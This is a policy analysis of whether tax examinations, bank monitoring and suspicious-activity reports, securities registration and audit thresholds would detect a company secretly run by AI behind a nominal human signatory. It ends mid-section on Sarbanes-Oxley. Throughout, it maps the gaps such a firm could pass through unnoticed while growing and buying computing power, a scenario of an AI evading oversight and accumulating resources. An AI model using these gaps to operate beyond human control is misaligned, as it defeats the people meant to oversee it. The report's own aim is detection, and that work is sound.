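Most returns are never read by a person. The best measure of how many are read is the share of returns for a given tax year that the IRS eventually examines. The latest usable year is 2021, because the IRS normally has three years to assess more tax and can still open examinations for later years. The final column below shows the chance that a business would go ten years without an examination if the 2021 rate continued and each year were independent.

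| Type of return | Examined, tax year 2015 | Examined, tax year 2021 | No examination in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.6% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Individuals with income of $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Partnerships | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99% |
| S corporations | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99% |
| All other corporations | 1.0% | 0.4% | 96% |
| Corporations with assets of $1 million to $5 million | 0.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
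| Corporations with assets of $10 million to $50 million | 6.1% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Corporations with assets of $1 billion to $5 billion | 29.8% | 5.7% | 56% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 35.9% | 1% |

At the overall corporate rate of 0.4%, for example, the chance of no examination in ten years is 0.996 to the tenth power, or 96%. Each retailer's profit appears on its owner's personal return, so the rows for individuals apply. If a retailer makes $300,000 a year and its owner has little other income, the chance of no examination in ten years is about 98%.

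Even that rate overstates how often an examiner would meet the owner. The IRS conducts most individual examinations by post, usually by asking for documents to support particular items. Of the 35,021 examinations it closed in fiscal year 2025 for people in this income band, 4,891 (14%) were field examinations, which generally take place in person. Combining that share with the overall examination rate, which covers a different year, gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 a year that an examiner meets either owner. More than 99% of corporate examinations, by contrast, were in the field.

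Examination rates rise steeply for the biggest companies. An AI-directed corporation with $20 billion in assets would almost certainly face several examinations in ten years, which supports the argument that growth brings scrutiny. But the scrutiny comes late in that growth, since a corporation with $40 million in assets could buy a great deal of computing power and still have a 90% chance of going unexamined for a decade. Partnerships can also be very large, and their overall examination rate is only 0.1%.

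Audit rates for more recent years will probably be lower still. The IRS closed 9,695 corporate audits in fiscal year 2020 and 7,495 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026). Companies with at least $20 billion in assets accounted for 281 of the 2025 audits and about 72% of the extra tax the IRS recommended in corporate audits. With fewer staff, the IRS has good reason to keep focusing on the largest companies, which means auditing companies the size of the retailers less often.

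The number of IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 19,612 a year later and 17,517 in January 2026, according to a report by the Treasury's tax inspector general cited in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The IRS also started fewer partnership examinations, down from 6,709 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,589 in 2025, according to the same report as cited in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed said they paused new examinations from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended that September.

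### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS picks some returns at random and others by computer screening. Its long-standing screening method scores each return on how likely an examination is to change the tax due, based on what examiners found in similar returns. A retailer whose advertising costs were far above normal for its sales would score higher. Examiners also follow leads from one return to another, such as from a partnership's return to its partners' returns.

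The IRS now uses AI to help select some taxpayers for examination. In September 2023 it announced that AI had helped it choose 75 of the largest American partnerships to examine. Their assets averaged more than $10 billion.

The IRS designs its selection tools to find unpaid tax, so better tools would not necessarily find AI-directed firms. Taxgirl reports that the IRS estimates taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, of which $539 billion came from returns that reported too little. A firm that reports its income accurately and pays on time adds nothing to either figure. If software makes fewer bookkeeping mistakes than human owners do, the tools might even give AI-directed firms lower scores than average.

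The IRS could in principle train a model to recognise AI-directed firms from the figures on their returns, but it would need a few hundred returns from firms it already knew to be AI-directed. It has no way to label those returns, because no line on the return records who makes the decisions.

### What an examiner would ask

A face-to-face examination could reveal much more than the forms. An examiner who visits a small business usually begins by asking how it started and what the owner does there, then asks who keeps the books, who handles the money and who can approve a payment. The examiner also asks about pricing, because a shop's usual markup can help show whether it has reported all its sales. If a retailer bought pans for $1 million and says it doubles the price, reported sales of $1.4 million would need explaining.

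The supervising owner could answer most of this from memory. The other signatory might know little beyond who opened the bank account. A careful examiner could well realise within an hour that the software runs the firm. But the examiner's job is to decide whether the figures are right, and who runs the firm would have almost no effect on the tax. If the invoices and bank statements agree with the return, the examiner can close the case with a note that the owner relies on software. Owners also have a right to send an accountant or lawyer to speak for them, and an examiner generally needs a summons to make the owner appear in person.

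### Why the answer would stay at the IRS

An examiner who learned that software ran a company could legally tell very few people. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and other information the IRS gathers about a taxpayer confidential unless a specific exception applies. An employee who wilfully discloses that information without authority commits a felony.

The exceptions mostly concern tax and crime. The IRS can share information with state tax agencies, which must protect it too. Federal prosecutors investigating a non-tax crime can ask a judge for an order to see a return. The IRS can also alert other agencies to possible federal crimes, but the rules are tighter for information that came from the taxpayer. Letting software run a kitchenware shop is not a crime, so an examiner would normally have no grounds to tell the Delaware registry, the securities regulator or an agency that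 monitors AI.

Taxpayers can agree to let others see their returns, and lenders often ask them to. A bank that got the AI-directed retailer's return this way would learn its sales and profit but not who set its prices. The examiner's notes, which might be more informative, would stay in the IRS's file. Some of those notes could become public if the owner fought the IRS in court, since court records are generally open. But an owner whose return is correct has little reason to go to court.

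### What would settle the question

The IRS is unusually well placed to find out whether an AI running a business makes any detectable difference to its tax data, because it already examines a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. In those examinations, it could ask each owner to explain a recent pricing decision and say when they last overruled the software, then compare the answers with the entries on the return. It could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

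The difficulty is the number of interviews. If one business in a hundred were AI-directed, finding 100 of them would take about 10,000 interviews, more than a fifth of the number of individual field examinations the IRS closed in fiscal year 2025. Academics could do a smaller version with owners who volunteered their returns, though signatories who ignore their companies seem unlikely to volunteer.

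The status of the ownerless LLC would be much easier to settle. The Treasury could add a sentence to its regulations saying that a business with no owners is a corporation and naming who must sign for it. The effect of the staff cuts will take time to measure, because the IRS can open examinations of most returns for 2024 until about April 2028. Reliable examination rates for 2024 won't appear until the IRS Data Book for fiscal year 2028.

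## What bank monitoring and suspicious-activity reports would notice

If any outsider notices that software runs a small private company, it will probably be the company's bank. The bank sees payments as they happen, while the IRS gets a summary months later. Bank staff can also phone the person named on the account and ask about a payment. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which FinCEN enforces, requires banks to watch for crime.

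### Opening the account

Customer due diligence means the checks a bank makes on who a customer is, who controls it and what activity to expect. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) introduced a duty for American banks to identify the individuals who own or control the companies they serve, because criminals and corrupt officials could otherwise use the financial system anonymously.

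eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires a company opening an account to name every individual who owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly, and one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or managing member. The company must name this second individual even if no one owns 25%, so it will have between one and five beneficial owners, according to the federal manual for bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

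Each kitchenware retailer would enter its signatory's name in both places. A firm with no people could not truthfully name a controller, just as it could not on the IRS form for a tax number.

The bank must verify that the people named are real, and copies of their identity documents are enough. It may rely on the customer's statement that these people own or control the company, unless it knows something that reasonably casts doubt on that statement.

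In ACAMS Today, Andres Knobel also worries about forged identities being used for bank accounts, and wants banks to make their checks "AI-proof". The EU has promised guidelines on remote checks by 2027. US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may accept a mobile driver's licence if they have the technology to read it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID* (2026). These licences are presumably harder to fake than a photograph of a passport, but that matters only for a firm with no people.

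The bank also asks what the account is for and uses the answers to build a profile of expected activity. Both retailers would probably describe an online kitchenware shop with about $250,000 a month in card receipts, regular payments to a few suppliers and hardly any cash. A bank could ask at this stage who picks the suppliers, but no rule requires it to.

### From an alert to a report

Once the account is open, monitoring software compares the account's payments with the profile and with patterns linked to crime. A bank might set an alert for any month in which a small business sends more than twice its usual amount. An analyst checks each alert against the account's history and public information about the business. If the payments still don't make sense, the bank may ask the customer for an invoice or an explanation.

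The bank may then have to file a suspicious-activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, this duty applies to transactions that total at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements, such as the reports banks make on large cash payments.
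- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report after it first detects the facts that call for one, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. It must also phone the authorities if the matter is urgent, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

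None of these triggers depends on who or what makes a company's decisions. The first covers attempts to hide who has "control" of money, but only money from illegal activity, so it would not cover profits from selling pans. Banks can also file reports voluntarily and are legally protected from being sued for doing so, but a voluntary report must still concern a possible violation of law.

Learning about the software could even make a bank less likely to report the AI-directed retailer. If an analyst wonders why the retailer pays suppliers at three in the morning, software that reorders stock overnight is a reasonable explanation, and the analyst can close the alert. The bank may keep no record of this, because FinCEN told banks in October 2025 that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious-activity report.

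### Behaviour that would stand out

The best argument that banks would notice an AI-directed firm rests on the third trigger, behaviour that is unusual for the customer, because a firm run by software might behave unusually. The consulting firm KPMG lists warning signs for accounts that AI agents operate, including bursts of small payments at all hours, one agent opening several accounts in quick succession, and transfers between agents with no clear business purpose. The two retailers would probably compare as follows.

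| Pattern | Why the AI-directed retailer might show it | Would the human-supervised retailer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at all hours | The software runs all night | Yes, unless the owner holds payments until morning |
| Money leaves soon after it arrives | The software pays for stock as soon as it has the cash | Yes |
| Sudden change of business | Nobody turns down a new product line | Less often, if the owner is cautious |
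| Unusually large order | Nobody cuts it | Less often, if the owner is cautious |
| Named controller can't explain a payment | The signatory never looked at it | Seldom |

The first two patterns come from the software, which both firms use, and the next two depend on how often the owner overrules it. Suppose both retailers usually send suppliers $125,000 a month, and the software proposes spending $300,000 before Christmas. The supervising owner cuts this to $200,000. If the bank's alert is set at twice the usual amount, only the AI-directed retailer triggers it. But the analyst would see a kitchenware shop buying Christmas stock from its regular supplier, and would probably close the alert once an invoice arrived. If the software had proposed $200,000 and the supervising owner had raised it to $300,000, only the supervised retailer would have triggered the alert.

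A change of business matters more, because an AI system would have to make one to turn trading profits into something else. If the retailer began to spend $100,000 a month on computing power, its payments would no longer match its profile, and the bank would probably notice within a few months. However, renting computing power is legal, and plenty of companies do it. Once the bank had a plausible business reason, it could update the profile.

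The phone call is the most promising step. Banks sometimes ring a customer to confirm a large transfer before releasing it, mainly to protect the customer from fraud. The supervising owner would probably remember the order, but the other signatory might never have heard of it, and the bank might then hold the payment. An analyst who already had doubts about the account might also suspect that the signatory was a front and file a SAR. That report could be the first official record suggesting that the person named as controller does not control the company.

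A bank usually calls an owner to ask about a payment only after something else has drawn attention to the account. Many honest owners would need to check with a bookkeeper before they could explain the payment.

### How many reports there are and who uses them

A report on the retailer would be one of millions filed each year. FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks and other depository institutions filed 2.8 million of them. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also uses FinCEN data, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. The difference between the fiscal and calendar year doesn't seem enough to explain the gap.

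FinCEN does not publish the share of SARs that anyone uses or the share of alerts that turn out to be false. The best figures are old and come from the industry. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, reported in 2018 that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank received follow-up questions from law enforcement on about 4% of its SARs. The group was arguing that the system was inefficient, so it had a reason to publicise low numbers. The 4% also leaves out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

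Investigators search the reports often. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal year 2025, most of them by federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. Its search tool is open to 464 agencies, including police forces, regulators and national security agencies. A SAR about an AI-directed firm could therefore reach many more officials than an IRS examiner's notes could, although none of them could make it public.

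Most of these searches probably start with a suspect. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the IRS's criminal investigators involved a main subject who already appeared in at least one report under the Bank Secrecy Act. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report, and SARs accounted for about nine in ten of those. The FBI linked 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to SARs or reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 86% said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination. Because the survey covered people who already used the tool, it doesn't show how useful a typical SAR is.

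A SAR on the lawful retailer would therefore probably sit in the database until someone had another reason to search for the firm or its signatory.

### When the firm commits fraud

Bank monitoring works much better against an AI-directed firm that breaks the law. Suppose the retailer took money for pans it never sent. Customers would dispute the charges, and the firm would probably move the money out before the card processor could reclaim it. The bank would have several reasons to file a SAR, which would name the signatory. Once the police questioned the signatory, that person would have a strong incentive to mention the software.

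*Horizon Scan*, a 2025 paper by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets international standards against money laundering, gives an example of this kind of inquiry. A financial institution noticed abnormal volumes, timings and amounts in a company's transactions and asked the company for photographs of its premises. Image analysis showed that the background closely matched a counterfeit document from another high-risk customer, and the institution concluded that the business was probably fictitious. This method exposes a business that doesn't exist, but the AI-directed retailer has real stock it could photograph.

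FATF discusses AI agents almost entirely as tools for criminals. In one scenario, agents launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling, and manage the hundreds of people who lend their bank accounts for it. FATF also expects criminals to train models on ordinary customers' payments so they can generate illicit payments that look genuine. A lawful AI-directed firm doesn't need to imitate ordinary payments, because its own are for real goods and services, such as pans and postage.

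The US Treasury's national risk assessments of March 2026 list AI tools among the means criminals use to move money, according to Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026).

### What officials have said about AI-run customers

FinCEN, FATF and American bank supervisors don't seem to have published anything on what a bank should do if it finds that AI runs a customer's lawful business. KPMG notes that AI agents have no special exemption and advises firms to assume that existing rules apply. Under those rules, the bank needs a human owner or controller and a reasonable explanation for the payments, and the AI-directed retailer can provide both.

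British regulators have come somewhat closer to the subject. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, recommends monitoring the move to more autonomous AI and considering whether the boundaries of regulation are still right. But the review is about retail finance, and Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports research for the FCA which found that about a fifth of consumers may be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. According to Mondaq, the FCA's separate scan of emerging technology considers fabricated audit trails and transaction histories, and AI that manipulates markets without a human carrying out the trades, all of which are again forms of misconduct.

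The law firm Freshfields (2026) thinks payment firms will need to distinguish an authorised agent acting within its limits from abnormal activity, perhaps by using the agent's identity token and the customer's original instruction. An American Banker opinion piece, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, proposes identifying each agent and its owner, assessing its risks, and monitoring it continuously. With such a system, a bank could tell that an agent had made a payment. But both retailers let software pay their suppliers, so the bank would also have to ask whether anyone reviews what the agent does.

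### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have mostly been reducing the checks on low-risk customers, which probably include both retailers. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. Banks can now concentrate on the first account, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. This gives them fewer chances to discover that the named controller no longer keeps up with the business.

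In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed reforming banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to let banks move resources to higher-risk areas. Three other federal regulators published matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank would then face little risk of supervisory action for missing unusual activity at one small kitchenware shop.

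The same reform would give banks credit for using AI in their monitoring, as Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* notes, though banks would use it to find crime. FinCEN proposed that the reform take effect 12 months after it issues a final rule.

On 17 November 2026, FinCEN also proposed changes to customer due diligence. The changes would make the February relief permanent and confirm that banks may ask for more information about beneficial owners where this could help reduce risk. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the new questions concern immigration status and permission to work, in line with an executive order. A bank could perhaps also ask whether an owner reviews the software's decisions, though FinCEN did not propose the change for that purpose. Comments are due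 by 19 January 2027.

FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The plan would have given investigators more data on firms that buy from foreign suppliers, though it wouldn't have recorded who or what decided to make a payment.

Banks may also hesitate to turn away a customer just because software runs it. A 2025 executive order told regulators to identify banks that had restricted services because of a customer's politics, religion or "lawful business activity". Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) adds that by June federal prosecutors had reportedly subpoenaed several of the largest banks over cases involving politics. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order protects an AI-directed firm,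 but a cautious bank might keep one as a customer to avoid the risk.

### Testing it on real accounts

A bank could test its monitoring without waiting for new rules. With the owners' consent, it could run the payment histories of firms known to be AI-directed, and of similar firms whose owners review decisions, through its monitoring software and compare the alert rates. Analysts who didn't know which firms were which could then review the alerts, phone the named controllers and guess whether a person or an AI was running each business.

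If 5% of supervised firms and 10% of AI-directed ones set off an alert, the bank would need about 435 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but there are probably not that many openly AI-directed firms yet. The phone calls could work with a much smaller sample if most supervising owners can explain their payments and most signatories at AI-directed firms can't.

Each SAR includes a written account of what the bank found suspicious. FinCEN could start by searching the accounts it already has for cases in which the named controller didn't seem to know the business, then check how many of those mention software. It could also ask banks to mark such reports with a standard phrase, as it did for deepfake fraud in 2024, and publish a yearly count without naming anyone. The count would miss any AI-directed firm that gave its bank no reason to file a report.

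## Size thresholds that exempt private firms from audit and disclosure

A private company's tax returns and bank records are confidential, and in the United States little other information about its finances is public. Most private American companies have no general duty to publish accounts or have them audited. Getting bigger rarely changes this, because the main duties depend on how a company raises money and how many investors it has.

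Few American companies report to the SEC. Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) puts the number at 5,976 in 2024, down from 6,996 in 2004. The country has 36.2 million small businesses, according to the SEC's *Report on the 45th Annual Forum* (2026), or about 6,000 for each company that reports.

### When a company must register with the SEC

A company that sells securities, such as shares, must either register the sale with the SEC or use an exemption listed in the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024). A company that sells shares to the general public normally has to register and publish audited accounts. It then files annual and quarterly reports, and must report events such as a change of control, often within four business days.

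A company may also have to register even if it makes no public offering. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires registration if the company has more than $10 million in total assets and enough shareholders. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) gives the number as either 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people and institutions that the SEC considers wealthy or expert enough to need less protection). The company has 120 days after the end of its financial year to register. A company that lists shares on an American exchange must also register, whatever its size.

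Section 12(g) applies only to companies that meet both the asset test and a shareholder test. A company with a single owner therefore need not register even if it has $10 billion in assets, although one with 2,000 shareholders must register with only $11 million. The shareholder count excludes employees who received their shares under a pay plan, which helps some large start-ups stay private.

The AI-directed retailer could therefore grow a great deal without registering. Suppose its sales start at $3 million and rise by 50% a year, and its pre-tax profit is 10% of sales. In its tenth year it would sell about $115 million of kitchenware, and its profits over the ten years would total about $34 million. It would probably have passed the $10 million asset test but would still have one owner.

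Few small companies grow this fast, but those that do have less reason to go public than they used to. Speakers at the SEC's 2026 forum suggested that companies avoid listing because private capital is abundant, being public is expensive, and investors can increasingly sell private shares to each other. A company that funds its growth from profit doesn't need outside investors.

### What a private sale of shares reveals

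A company can usually raise outside money without registering the offering with the SEC. Disclosure requirements vary widely among the exemptions that allow this, according to the SEC's summary of them.

| Exemption | Most a company can raise in 12 months | What it files | Accounts in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4(a)(2), private sales | No limit | Nothing | None |
| Rule 506, private placements | No limit | Form D | None |
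| Rule 504 | $10 million | Form D | None |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $5 million | Form C | Two years, which an accountant may have to review or audit |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million | Form 1-A | Two years |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million | Form 1-A | Two years, audited |

Form D is a short public notice that a company files within 15 days of the first sale in an exempt securities offering. It gives the company's address, industry, executive officers, directors and promoters (roughly, its founders). The company can decline to give its revenue. According to the SEC's *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008), the address can't be a post office box, because enforcement officials need to be able to find the company and the people responsible for the sale.

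The form used to require companies to name everyone who owned at least 10% of a class of shares. The SEC dropped this requirement in 2008, partly for privacy, despite objections that state regulators used the names to check for people with a record of violations. It kept the rule that companies must identify officers and directors by what they do, regardless of their titles, and expected this to produce "public reporting of all of a company's principal policymakers".

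Form D would leave out an AI that sets a firm's policy. The SEC's *Guide to Definitions of Terms Used in Form D* (2017) defines an executive officer as a president, certain vice presidents, or any other officer or person who makes policy for the company, and software is not a person.

Form D could still show a small difference between the two kitchenware retailers. Suppose each sold 10% of its business to an outside investor and filed the form. The supervising owner is plainly an executive officer because they make policy. A careful lawyer might list the other retailer's signatory, who makes no policy, only as a promoter. But anyone with the title of president counts as an executive officer even if they do nothing, and most small companies would probably tick the executive officer box without much thought.

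The form also goes out of date. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) requires a company to correct material errors and to update the form each year while the sale continues, but not to report changes after the sale ends. If the founder stopped making decisions a year after the sale ended, the company would not have to update the form.

Form D gives some support to the weak claim that an outsider could find a responsible human. According to an SEC (2026) staff guide, whoever files the form must log in with individual credentials, and anyone can read it afterwards. Neither retailer has filed one, because neither has sold any shares.

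### Proposals to reduce reporting by public companies

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying its size categories for public companies and reducing what many of them have to report. The categories depend largely on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't own. The threshold for the largest category, "large accelerated filers", would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and a company would have to stay above it for two years running. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) notes that all other companies would be exempt from the requirement for an auditor to report on their internal controls.

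Newly listed companies would also have to wait at least 60 months, up from 12, before joining the top category, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of public companies would fall into the category with lighter requirements, up from 64.6% (Mondaq). Those with no more than $35 million in assets would get extra time to file. Comments were due by 20 July 2026 (Reed Smith, 2026).

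On 5 May 2026, the SEC also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, as President Trump had called for in September 2025. Any company that now files quarterly reports could choose the new schedule, whatever its size, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). As of 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which includes criticism from a group of professors who think the SEC overstates the benefits.

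The new size definitions that the SEC adopted in November 2026 cover mutual funds and investment advisers, not trading companies, according to Law360's *SEC Classifies More Funds, Advisers As 'Small Entities'*.

These proposals would mainly weaken the argument that an AI-directed firm becomes more visible once it goes public. With half-yearly reports, a listed company that handed its decisions to software in January might not publish accounts covering the change until the summer. The proposals would not affect a private retailer, which doesn't report to the SEC.

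### Public accounts in the United Kingdom

The UK requires much more of small companies. Almost every limited company, including one with a single owner, files yearly accounts at Companies House, where anyone can read them. But a small company can usually skip the audit, and it can leave out its profit and loss account, so the public often sees only what it owns and owes.

The British government's guide, *Audit exemption for private limited companies*, gives three limits for financial years that begin on or after 6 April 2025. A company may qualify for the exemption if it meets any two of them:

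- Its turnover is no more than £15 million.
- Its assets are worth no more than £7.5 million.
- It has 50 or fewer employees on average.

The turnover and asset limits were £10.2 million and £5.1 million before that date, and the employee limit stayed the same. ACCA's *Ten things checking audit thresholds* explains that a company stops being small only after it exceeds the limits for two consecutive years. Some companies can't use the exemption, including public companies, banks and insurers. A company in a group has to consider the size of the whole group.

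A firm with no employees always meets the headcount test, so it needs to meet only one of the two financial tests to be exempt. It could have £200 million in assets if its turnover were under £15 million, or sell £200 million of goods a year if it kept its assets below £7.5 million, perhaps by having suppliers ship directly to customers. A firm with 60 employees would lose the exemption if it exceeded either financial limit.

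The difference can be several years. Suppose a British version of the retailer starts with sales of £2.3 million and grows by 50% a year. It makes a 10% profit, pays a quarter of that in tax and keeps the rest in the company as its only assets. Turnover passes £15 million in the sixth year, but assets don't pass £7.5 million until the eighth, so the first compulsory audit covers the ninth year, when sales are about £59 million. If the firm had employed 60 people from the sixth year, the first audit would have covered the seventh, when sales were about £26 million.

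The retailer might count as a "micro-entity" at the start, which would let it file the simplest accounts. ICAEW's *Changes to company size thresholds* lists the limits as £1 million in turnover, £500,000 in assets and ten employees, and again a company needs to meet only two. With no staff and less than £500,000 in stock and cash, the retailer would qualify despite its £2.3 million in sales. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, by contrast, a company without staff could not use the exemption for large companies.

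From 1 April 2028, small firms will have to file profit and loss accounts with Companies House, though they can opt out of publishing them, according to *UK Government confirms Companies House accounts and filing reforms will go ahead* (Scott, 2026). Officials could then search for companies with large profits and no staff. The public could do this only for companies that had not opted out.

### The European Union

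EU accounting law uses the same three tests. A company is small if it stays within at least two of these limits: €10 million in turnover, €5 million in assets and 50 employees. Member states can raise the financial limits to €15 million and €7.5 million, as Germany has. EU law requires audits for medium-sized and large companies and lets each country decide whether to require them for small ones.

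Small companies in the EU still publish at least a balance sheet, though countries can let them keep their profit and loss accounts private. As in the UK, a firm with no employees stops being small only if it exceeds both financial limits.

### Duties that depend on what a company does

Some activities bring disclosure duties even for a company with one owner, most commonly through licensing. A kitchenware shop needs few licences, but a company must apply to a regulator to transmit money, sell insurance or trade shares for customers. These regulators usually check the backgrounds and experience of the people in charge, and many ask for audited accounts. An applicant who knew nothing about the business might struggle to answer the regulator's questions, so applying for a licence probably tests the signatory better than any company registry does.

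An investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares also generally has to file a public report, Schedule 13D, within five business days. The report names the investor's directors, executive officers and controllers, and states where the money came from and why the investor bought the shares. Investors that don't seek influence over the company can file a shorter form. Five per cent of a company worth $200 million costs about $10 million, which the AI-directed retailer could afford within ten years if it grew at the rate above. The person signing the retailer's report would have to give a reason for the purchase, and might have to get that reason from the software.

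An investor that manages at least $100 million of listed American securities must also publish its holdings every quarter, even if it invests only its own money. Anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The registration is confidential, and brokers must keep records of the trader's orders. Registration would be a poor way to identify AI-directed firms, because many large traders already let software choose their trades.

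Size alone sometimes obliges a private company to disclose information. A California law passed in 2023 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue, including private ones, to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Business groups have challenged the law in court. Even if it is upheld, an emissions report would not show who runs the company.

### Audits that lenders and customers ask for

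Private companies often pay for audits that no law requires. A bank might make one a condition of a large loan, and an insurer or a major customer might want one before it relies on the company. *UK audit exemption thresholds for small companies*, by the accountants Rayner Essex, warns that British firms may still need an audit to meet their lenders' requirements. Each lender or customer sets its own terms, so there is no standard size at which this happens. For a smaller loan, a bank may accept a review, in which an accountant asks questions and looks for odd figures but doesn't test the evidence as an auditor would.

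An audit would probably reveal more about the AI-directed retailer than any other check a private company is likely to face. Auditors have to understand how a company approves and records its transactions, and they ask its managers about the risk of fraud. An auditor who asked how supplier contracts are approved would soon find that the person who signs them doesn't read them.

However, few people would hear about it. The auditor's published opinion covers whether the accounts are fair, and they could be. American auditors must write to a private company's managers, and to whoever oversees them, about serious weaknesses in its controls. At the AI-directed retailer, the signatory fills both roles and may not read the letter. A lender could ask for a copy, but a company that pays for its own growth may never have a lender.

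### How large the retailer could grow

The table assumes that the AI-directed retailer keeps one owner and no employees, and pays for its growth out of profit.

| Duty | What triggers it | How large the retailer could grow first |
|---|---|---|
| SEC registration through a sale or listing | Selling shares to the public or listing them | Any size |
| SEC registration under section 12(g) | More than $10 million in assets, and 2,000 holders or 500 non-accredited ones | Any size |
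| Form D | Selling shares under certain private-offering exemptions | Any size |
| Audit in the United States | No general legal requirement for private companies | Any size |
| Audit in the UK | Exceeding two of the three size limits for two years | Until it exceeds both £15 million in turnover and £7.5 million in assets |
| Audit in the EU | Exceeding two of the three size limits for two years | Until it exceeds both €10 million in turnover and €5 million in assets, or higher national limits |
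| Schedule 13D or its shorter version | Owning more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | Any size, if it buys no such stake |
| Large-trader registration | Trading $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month | Any size, if it trades less than this |
| Audit for a lender or customer | A term in a contract | Any size, if nobody it deals with asks |

If the retailer took on 2,000 small investors, the second row would change to $10 million in assets.

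### What this means for early detection

In the UK and the EU, an AI-directed firm becomes somewhat more visible as it grows, because a firm that keeps its profits eventually needs an audit. In the United States, this is true mainly of firms that take outside money. The rules there exist to protect investors, so a firm without outside investors can become rich without triggering them. This especially hinders early detection of AI-directed firms, because a profitable one with no payroll may need less outside money than most growing companies.

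In Britain, a company's filed accounts could provide an earlier warning than its audit. A researcher can search the register for companies with no employees and more than £7.5 million in assets, though many of the results would be ordinary property and holding companies. Nobody can run that search on private American companies, because they don't file such accounts.

The UK could require an audit whenever a company exceeded either financial limit, regardless of headcount. In the example above, the retailer's first audit would then come in the seventh year instead of the ninth. The rule would also impose audits on many harmless companies that own a building and employ nobody, and the auditor would still have no duty to tell the public that software ran the firm.

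An AI-directed firm could spend its money before any of these duties applied. The American retailer, for example, could rent computing power with $20 million of its profits without having to register with the SEC, publish accounts or hire an auditor.

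## Officer certification and internal-control audits at listed companies

The top officers of a listed American company must personally vouch for its accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly vouch for false ones. Many listed companies must also pay an auditor to test how they approve and record transactions. Both duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. No other general business law in the United States tests human accountability as strictly, so the filings it requires should be the most likely to expose a firm directed by AI.

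Suppose both kitchenware retailers go public and grow to $900 million in sales. Each company's signatory is now both its chief executive and its finance chief. Stock-exchange rules require each company to have an audit committee of independent directors, who oversee the accounts.

### What the officers certify

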